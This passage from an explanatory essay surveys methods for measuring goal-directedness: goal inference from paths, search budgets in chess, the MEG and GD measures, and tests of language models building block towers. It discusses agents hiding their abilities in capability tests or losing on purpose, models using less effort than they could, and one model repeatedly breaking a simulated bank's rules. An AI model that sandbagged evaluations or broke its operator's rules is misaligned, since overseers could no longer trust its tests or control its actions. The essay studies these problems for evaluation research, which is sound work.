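A third possible goal is to waste the key, which would make the observation certain. If all three goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability of this one after the observation would be 74 per cent, and that of the blue gem 22 per cent. If the observer gave it a prior probability of one in a thousand, it would rise only to about 0.6 per cent, and the blue gem would be at 85 per cent. The conclusion that the agent tried and failed therefore depends on the observer's prior belief that hardly anyone wants to waste keys.

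In a pilot study, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to infer goals from ten recorded paths, six of which were inefficient or failed. The program's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with people's average judgments, compared with 0.51 for a standard method that assumes an agent knows the best plan but sometimes acts at random. Three-quarters of the way through a path, the program ranked the true goal first in 74 per cent of the mazes, which had three possible goals each. Its accuracy was 91 per cent when agents stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words.

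The agents in those tests planned either perfectly or as the program assumed. When other simulated agents gave up searching much sooner, accuracy in the mazes fell from 73 to 53 per cent. With five real people, accuracy was 79 per cent in the mazes and 73 per cent with the blocks. These are good results for choosing between a few sensible goals, but the tests never included the possibility that someone wanted to fail. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that people's possible goals are endless.

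### Estimating how far chess players search

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, estimated search budgets from people's choices. They objected to the usual model of imperfect choice, in which:

P(a) is proportional to exp(β × value of a)

Here a larger β means fewer mistakes. The formula uses the true value of each action and ignores how hard that value is to work out. Jacob and colleagues imagine an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one, but goes to the blue star when the route to the orange one is harder to find, even if it isn't longer. No single goal makes it optimal to choose orange in one case and blue in the other. A limit on how far the agent can search would explain both choices. If that is the explanation, a hint at the start should send the agent to the orange star.

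Their model instead assumes that the agent searches until its budget runs out and then acts on what it has found. It estimates how likely each budget is for a given group of agents. They first tested it on five simulated agents in mazes with five exits, each worth a different amount. The model recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44 per cent of the agents' next steps, compared with 20 per cent for the usual model. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to wrong estimates of what the exits were worth to the agents, so the model could misjudge an agent's goals even when its estimate of the agent's budget was almost exact.

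To model chess players, researchers trained a network on about 6 million human moves, then used about 75,000 moves to estimate how much tree search best explained the choices of different groups. The estimated search budgets were larger for higher-rated players, against stronger opponents and in games with more time. The model predicted 44.2 per cent of moves when budgets varied by group, 43.6 per cent when everyone had the same budget and 42.1 per cent with no search.

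The budgets vary as we would expect if people were trying to win and thinking harder when they could. But Jacob and colleagues assumed that everyone wanted to win and estimated only the budgets. If some players had lost on purpose, their estimated budgets would probably have been small. People also choose which games to play, so the comparison between time limits isn't an experiment, and those who choose slow games may differ in other ways.

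### Changing the conditions

An observer who can change the conditions learns more than one who only watches. The losing player's moves so far fit several explanations, but these disagree about what he would do with more time, a hint or a different reward:

| Explanation | More time | A warning that taking the pawn loses the queen | A prize for losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak player trying to win | Scores more | Makes the quiet move | Starts giving pieces away |
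| Better player trying to lose | Scores no more, perhaps less | Takes the pawn | Carries on as before |
| Always makes the same moves | No change | Takes the pawn | No change |

Suppose a weak player trying to win and a player trying to lose would each take the pawn 90 per cent of the time without a warning. We could watch a player do this a thousand times without learning which of the two he is. Suppose also that, after a warning, the weak player makes the quiet move 80 per cent of the time, while the player trying to lose makes it only 10 per cent of the time, to avoid suspicion. One quiet move after a warning then multiplies the odds that he is trying to win by eight. Three in similar positions multiply the odds by 512, if his choices are independent.

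Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to interventions, because the policy in their set-up already covers what the agent would do after a warning or with more time. Someone could always write a new trivial goal to fit the results, but a goal written afterwards can't be used to predict them. If a goal that lists the agent's moves is fixed before the next test, it will usually fail that test. The pairs of goal and planner that pass every test describe the same process in different ways, as when both signs are reversed for the weak player.

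Results that don't improve are harder to interpret than results that do. More time won't stop a chess program that overvalues its knights from making losing trades, and a beginner may not understand a hint, even if both are trying to win. Improvement can also mislead if two goals usually go together. A player who loves brilliant attacks will find more of them with extra time, and will probably win more games too. To learn whether he wants brilliance or wins, an observer would have to offer him a choice between a dull win and a brilliant attack that only draws.

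Researchers can directly change how a program chooses, as Sandmann and colleagues did when they reduced the weight Leela's network gave to the opponent's threats. The improvement that followed is weaker evidence of an aim than a response to a hint would be, because the researchers changed how the network chooses instead of showing it a better option.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which a player's action fits two motives, but would fit only one if she could see her opponent's hand. Alice has a full house, which only four tens can beat, and Bob is betting very confidently. Alice calls, which means that she matches his bet and they compare hands. She may want his money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. If she could see that his hand was weaker, she would still call if she wanted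 the money, but she would fold if she wanted to flatter him.

They also write the two versions of Alice as short programs. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Anyone who read the program would know what she wanted without having to show her Bob's hand, as long as the number labelled "chance of winning" really tracks her chance of winning.

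## Can trying be measured separately from succeeding?

Few agents are as easy to read as the two short programs for Alice, so observers often have to judge how hard an agent is trying from its results. A success rate alone isn't enough, because a beginner doing his best and a strong player who isn't trying may both score 20 per cent. Lassiter and Bent (2026) survey tests for AI agents in *Defining AI Agents* and treat goal-directed behaviour as the ability to form, understand and achieve objectives. On that definition, the beginner counts as less goal-directed just because he is weak.

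### Predicting behaviour better than chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), based on Dennett's intentional stance. MEG measures how much better an observer can predict an agent's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by assuming that it acts at random.

Their running example is a mouse with a piece of cheese to its left or right, each equally likely. The mouse observes where the cheese is and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. To find its MEG for the goal of getting cheese, an observer does the following:

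1. Assign a utility of +1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it.
2. Describe a model mouse for every possible rate of success, from always getting the cheese to never getting it. Each model mouse is as random as its success rate allows, which is what "maximum entropy" means here. It follows the usual model of imperfect choice, with probabilities proportional to exp(β × expected utility). If β is 0 it moves at random, if β is large it nearly always goes to the cheese, and if β is negative it tends to avoid the cheese.
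3. Find the model mouse that best predicts the real one. Here β is 0.69, which gives an 80 per cent chance of moving towards the cheese.
4. Take the natural logarithm of the probability that this model gives to each of the real mouse's moves, average these, and subtract the same average for random choice.

For a single decision with n options, the formula is:

MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [ln P_β(action) − ln(1/n)]

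The mouse scores 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5, or 0.19. If it always went to the cheese, it would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. So does one that always turns left, because assuming it wants cheese doesn't help predict its moves.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the strength of the evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal rather than acting at random. Twenty moves at 0.19 each add up to about 3.9, which means that the best model mouse typically gives the whole record about 47 times the probability that random choice does.

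A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since a model mouse with an extremely negative β predicts it perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result because they want to measure how unlikely a performance is to be an accident. They also suggest a variant that makes the score negative when an agent does worse than random, which would give this mouse −0.69.

Neither version of the measure shows what the mouse wants. A mouse that hates cheese would run away from it every time, but so would a hungry mouse whose nose confuses left and right, even though it would be trying to reach the cheese. The original measure gives both mice the same high score, and the variant gives both the same low score.

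### Experiments beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a simulated 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. On 30 per cent of moves, wind pushes the agent up an extra square. It gets +10 in the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

The first experiment made agents worse by having them move at random some of the time. An agent that made 10 per cent of its moves at random scored 2.4 for the goal of collecting rewards. The score fell to 0.95 at 30 per cent, 0.20 at 50 per cent and 0.003 at 70 per cent.

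They also used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted each agent. For the agent with 10 per cent random moves, they found one that scored 26.1, more than ten times the score for the actual rewards. This is probably because the agent's mistakes differ from those of the model agents MEG uses. The model agents make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while an agent that sometimes moves at random is as likely to do so beside a cliff as anywhere else. A better-fitting utility function may therefore not be the one the agent was pursuing.

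In the second experiment, every agent was optimal but the goal region varied in size:

| Squares in the goal region | MEG for the actual rewards | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The scores for the actual rewards roughly halved when the goal became easier to reach, even though no agent could have done better. MacDermott and colleagues explain that doing well at a task is weaker evidence of deliberate optimization if many policies do well at it. The search found utility functions that still scored highly because the agents headed for the nearest goal squares, as an agent that wanted only those squares would.

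MEG also does not reliably separate ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a target only through some intermediate state, it scores at least as high for that state as for the target. A mouse that has to press a lever to get cheese would score at least as high for some goal concerning the lever as for getting the cheese. An observer can measure MEG only for the states the agent reaches, leaving out its actions, to avoid the trivial goal of doing whatever the agent does. But the score can then be misleadingly low if the observer leaves out the thing the agent wants.

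MEG is a graded version of the true-odds standard, because it compares the agent's choices with their expected utilities in the real environment. Unlike that standard, it also gives a high score to an agent that reliably chooses the worst option. The observer can allow for missing information by calculating the expected utilities from what the agent observes, but MEG makes no separate allowance for bad reasoning.

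### Comparing an agent with its own abilities

Tom Everitt, who also worked on MEG, later helped to design a measure that takes ability into account. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their formula is:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of capabilities − random result)

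If an agent would average 2 by playing randomly and 10 by using its capabilities fully, and it actually averages 7, its score is (7 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.625. The score is the same even if a better agent could have averaged 20. A weaker agent that averages 4, the most it can, scores 1 despite its worse result. If the first agent averaged 0, it would score −0.25 because it did worse than random play. A score above 1 means the estimate of the agent's capabilities was too low.

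The two measures can be compared on five mice, if the observer sees only where the cheese is and where each mouse goes, but has tested their noses beforehand:

| Mouse | Moves towards the cheese | MEG | GD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, with a perfect nose | 100% | 0.69 | 1 |
| Hungry, with a nose that is right 80% of the time | 80% | 0.19 | 1 |
| Half-hearted, with a perfect nose | 80% | 0.19 | 0.6 |
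| Not hungry, with a perfect nose | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Hungry, with no sense of smell | 50% | 0 | 0/0 |

The second and third mice behave identically, so MEG can't distinguish them, but GD can because it also uses information about their noses. If the observer could also record what the second mouse smelled on each occasion, the mouse's MEG would rise to 0.69, since it always follows its nose. The last mouse has no GD value, which seems right, because its behaviour would be the same however much it wanted the cheese.

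GD is closest to the best-program standard, but it holds the agent's capabilities fixed rather than the machine it runs on. It doesn't measure whether the agent prefers the options it expects to yield most. A stored list of moves could score 1 if it made full use of the capabilities the observer attributed to it.

### Measuring blocks and building towers

Everitt and colleagues applied the formula to language models in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high. A model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error of typically about 10 per cent. The four main tasks were:

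| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the highest possible tower from two blocks | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as high as possible | Listing the possible divisions, working out their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same, but also build the towers | As for cognitive effort, plus building a given pair of towers |
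| Combined | Do the same without being told the heights | All of these |

One experiment made building harder by replacing 20 per cent of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes adding an irrelevant Wikipedia passage to the messages it received.

The researchers used simulations to estimate what the model would achieve with full effort. For information gathering, they first asked the model only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then added errors drawn from this record to the true heights of the blocks in the main task, picked the two blocks that seemed highest, and calculated the true height of a tower built from them. They ran 10,000 simulations for each task and setting.

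Suppose the blocks are 9, 8 and 6 centimetres high. The tallest two-block tower is 17 centimetres, and a random pair averages 15.33. If the simulated model picks the best pair 90 per cent of the time and otherwise builds a tower of 15 centimetres, it averages 16.8, which is 1.47 above random. A real model whose towers average 16.2 is 0.87 above random, so its GD is 0.87 / 1.47, or 0.59.

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They ran each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models fell short of a score of 1, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfalls were small enough to be due to chance.

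Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when estimating a height was the whole task, which was the clearest sign of low effort. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking any.

The scores also differed from success. No model was perfect at planning and building, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high because they built about as well in the full task as when they only had to build. GPT-4o built almost perfectly when it only had to build but did no better than the others at the full task, so it scored lower.

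The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as evidence that goal-directedness is a property of the model and not just of the task. In a further test, a tower fell while the model was building it, and the model could give up or start again. The models' persistence broadly matched their scores, except for the Gemini models. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it still performed well below what its capabilities allowed.

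### Testing the assumptions

GD depends on a complete list of the relevant capabilities. Knowing how to combine the steps is a capability too, and a model that lacks it could do well on every separate test and badly on the whole task. Everitt and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, but in three of the four tasks the researchers had to add a hint that the first arrangement a model thought of might not be the best. Without the hint, some of the shortfall could have come from misunderstanding the task.

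The longer conversations in the main tasks could also have confused the models. To check, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through all the steps, one at a time, in a single long conversation. The models generally did better than on the main tasks, so conversation length doesn't explain most of the shortfall, though it may explain some of it for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Testing a chess player's limits outside his games can also fail to measure whether he notices danger without being prompted. If he passes a test on spotting threats to his queen but still loses it in games, where nobody tells him when to look, he will seem not to be trying.

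The measure also assumes that the agent was trying in the capability tests. Suppose an agent could earn 10 but makes so little effort in those tests that the simulation predicts 7. If it then earns 7, it scores 1 instead of 0.625. An agent that hid its abilities in the tests could score even higher.

Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks require less goal-directedness than long ones. They argue that if this were false, the models would have scored 1, or the length of the conversation would have explained why they scored lower. This shows that the models used their capabilities more fully in the short tasks, but not that they used them fully. In one test, Gemini 1.5 Flash could take as many measurements as it liked, but it took three and gave their average. For a block of that height, the average of three readings is typically off by about 0.55 centimetres, and the average of thirty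 by about 0.17. The published scores may therefore be too high.

A low GD score could also result from a second goal, because GD measures only how far an agent pursues the goal in its instructions. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and that people and animals similarly save energy. An agent that earns 7 points when it could earn 10 might be perfectly maximizing points minus effort.

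### Results for newer models

The models Everitt and colleagues tested are now old. In *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) made a related comparison for 15 newer ones. They used scores from standard benchmarks to predict how well each model would carry out the steps of a task, such as choosing the next action or recovering from an error. They compared these predictions with what the models did in 1,451 simulated conversations with bank customers. They predicted each developer's models using only data from other developers' models.

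| Model | Observed score out of 100 | Predicted score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 70.7 | 62.7 | +8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72.8 | 66.5 | +6.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.1 | 68.3 | −3.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8 | 68.5 | −13.7 |

The predictions were wrong by 4.5 points on average, so small differences mean little. More importantly, each model is compared with other models, not with the best it could do. If every model made only half the effort it could, the differences could all still be zero. The comparison is therefore not a replacement for GD, and it covers only one kind of work.

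Guo and colleagues also restarted three models from the same points in earlier conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro broke the bank's rules repeatedly and more often than the other two, while Claude Fable 5 broke them only occasionally. Telling the models to check the requirements before acting left this pattern largely unchanged. This is evidence of a stable difference between the models, but it doesn't show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro was unable to follow the rules or gave them too little weight.

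### The objection to measuring behaviour

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from an agent's behaviour or from its internal states. They hold that a goal-directedness score only shows how well a formal model fits the system it describes.

Several of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples concern goals that an agent can't affect. If there is no cheese, a mouse searching for it does no better than one wandering about, so an observer can't tell them apart by their results. Nor can an observer tell whether a mouse wants to reach a black hole if both directions lead to it. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that MEG is too permissive, because it treats every mouse as equally goal-directed towards the missing cheese. But every mouse scores 0, and MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence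 for a goal doesn't necessarily mean that the agent lacks it. The natural remedy is to test the mouse where there is cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that the measure of Everitt and colleagues might avoid some of these problems, since it takes the agent's capabilities into account.

Another problem is how finely to describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese now, or just an end to its hunger. MacDermott and colleagues could reply that an observer can compare these goals by changing the conditions, such as by swapping the cheese for bread. This works for any two goals the observer has thought of, but no experiment can rule out all the others, as with the underdetermination of goals in general. Everitt and colleagues largely avoid the problem by specifying the goal themselves.

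Rajcic and Søgaard's third reason is that agents respond to each other. They imagine two mice that can both smell the cheese and watch each other. If one moves away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell or it may be bluffing, and the other mouse's best move depends on which. The formal model behind MEG treats everything except one agent as a fixed environment. Models of several agents exist, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions, and the observer has to assume a lot about what the agents know.

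MEG is seriously limited in practice because the calculation can be too long to carry out, though it can still have a definite answer. An observer can also hold the other agent fixed, for example by having every chess player face the same program. The score then applies only to games against that program, and a player who tries to bluff it may look weaker than he would against a person.

### The objection to looking inside

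According to Rajcic and Søgaard, examining an agent's internal states doesn't solve the problem either. Two systems can pursue the same goal by entirely different mechanisms, so a method that detects the goal in one may miss it in the other. A goal may also depend partly on the world outside the agent. A mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow might represent only "yellow", even if an observer would say it is looking for cheese.

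Rajcic and Søgaard support this with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks of sorting points into groups. They then trained other programs to predict which task a network had learned from its weights, the numbers it had learned in training. These programs did no better than guessing, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded.

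That conclusion is too strong. They admit that the programs that read the weights could be responsible for the failure. Giving a network some points to sort would presumably have revealed its task, so its weights must have contained that information in some form. It is also doubtful that a network that sorts points has a goal. The methods that found traces of look-ahead in chess networks used a network's activity while it was choosing a move, not its stored weights.

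Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, took this approach with GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI. The model had to navigate grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. The researchers trained a small network to use the model's internal activity to identify what the model seemed to represent in each square, such as a wall or the goal. This produced a rough map of the model's beliefs, with about 70 per cent of squares correct.

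They then judged each move twice, once on the real grid and once on the decoded map. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. In these cases, the model may have been heading for the goal but mistaken about where things were. This method comes closer to the own-estimate standard than MEG or GD does, because an agent that acts sensibly on false beliefs can still score well. It still assumes that the goal is known and that the agent should have found the shortest route on its map.

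The evidence that the model was using this map is weak. Some of the matches could be due to chance, because on a fairly open grid two of the four directions often lead towards the goal. Over all moves, the decoded map explained the model's choices less well than the real grid did. Arghal and colleagues suggest that this is because they reduced blurred beliefs about position to a single square. When they altered the model's internal activity, its choices changed only if they altered every layer at once. They leave open whether the decoded representations cause the model's moves.

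The model also had habits that a better map wouldn't explain. The researchers placed a useless key in some grids, and the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. In those grids, 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect it had learned from games to associate keys with progress. An observer could call this a second goal or a mistake about how to reach the first.

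Rajcic and Søgaard still accept that these measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, and they recommend watching agents in realistic simulations instead of trying to detect particular goals. But whoever runs a simulation has to decide what to record and what counts as persistence.

A score that depends on assumptions can be objective once people agree on the assumptions. Two observers who use the same goal, random baseline and list of capabilities will get the same GD for an agent, apart from sampling error. But they may reasonably disagree about the list. If an agent earns 7 because it never thinks of measuring a block twice, one observer may say that it could have earned 10 and give it a GD of 0.625. Another may say that the agent lacks the capability to think of a second measurement, and give it a GD of 1.
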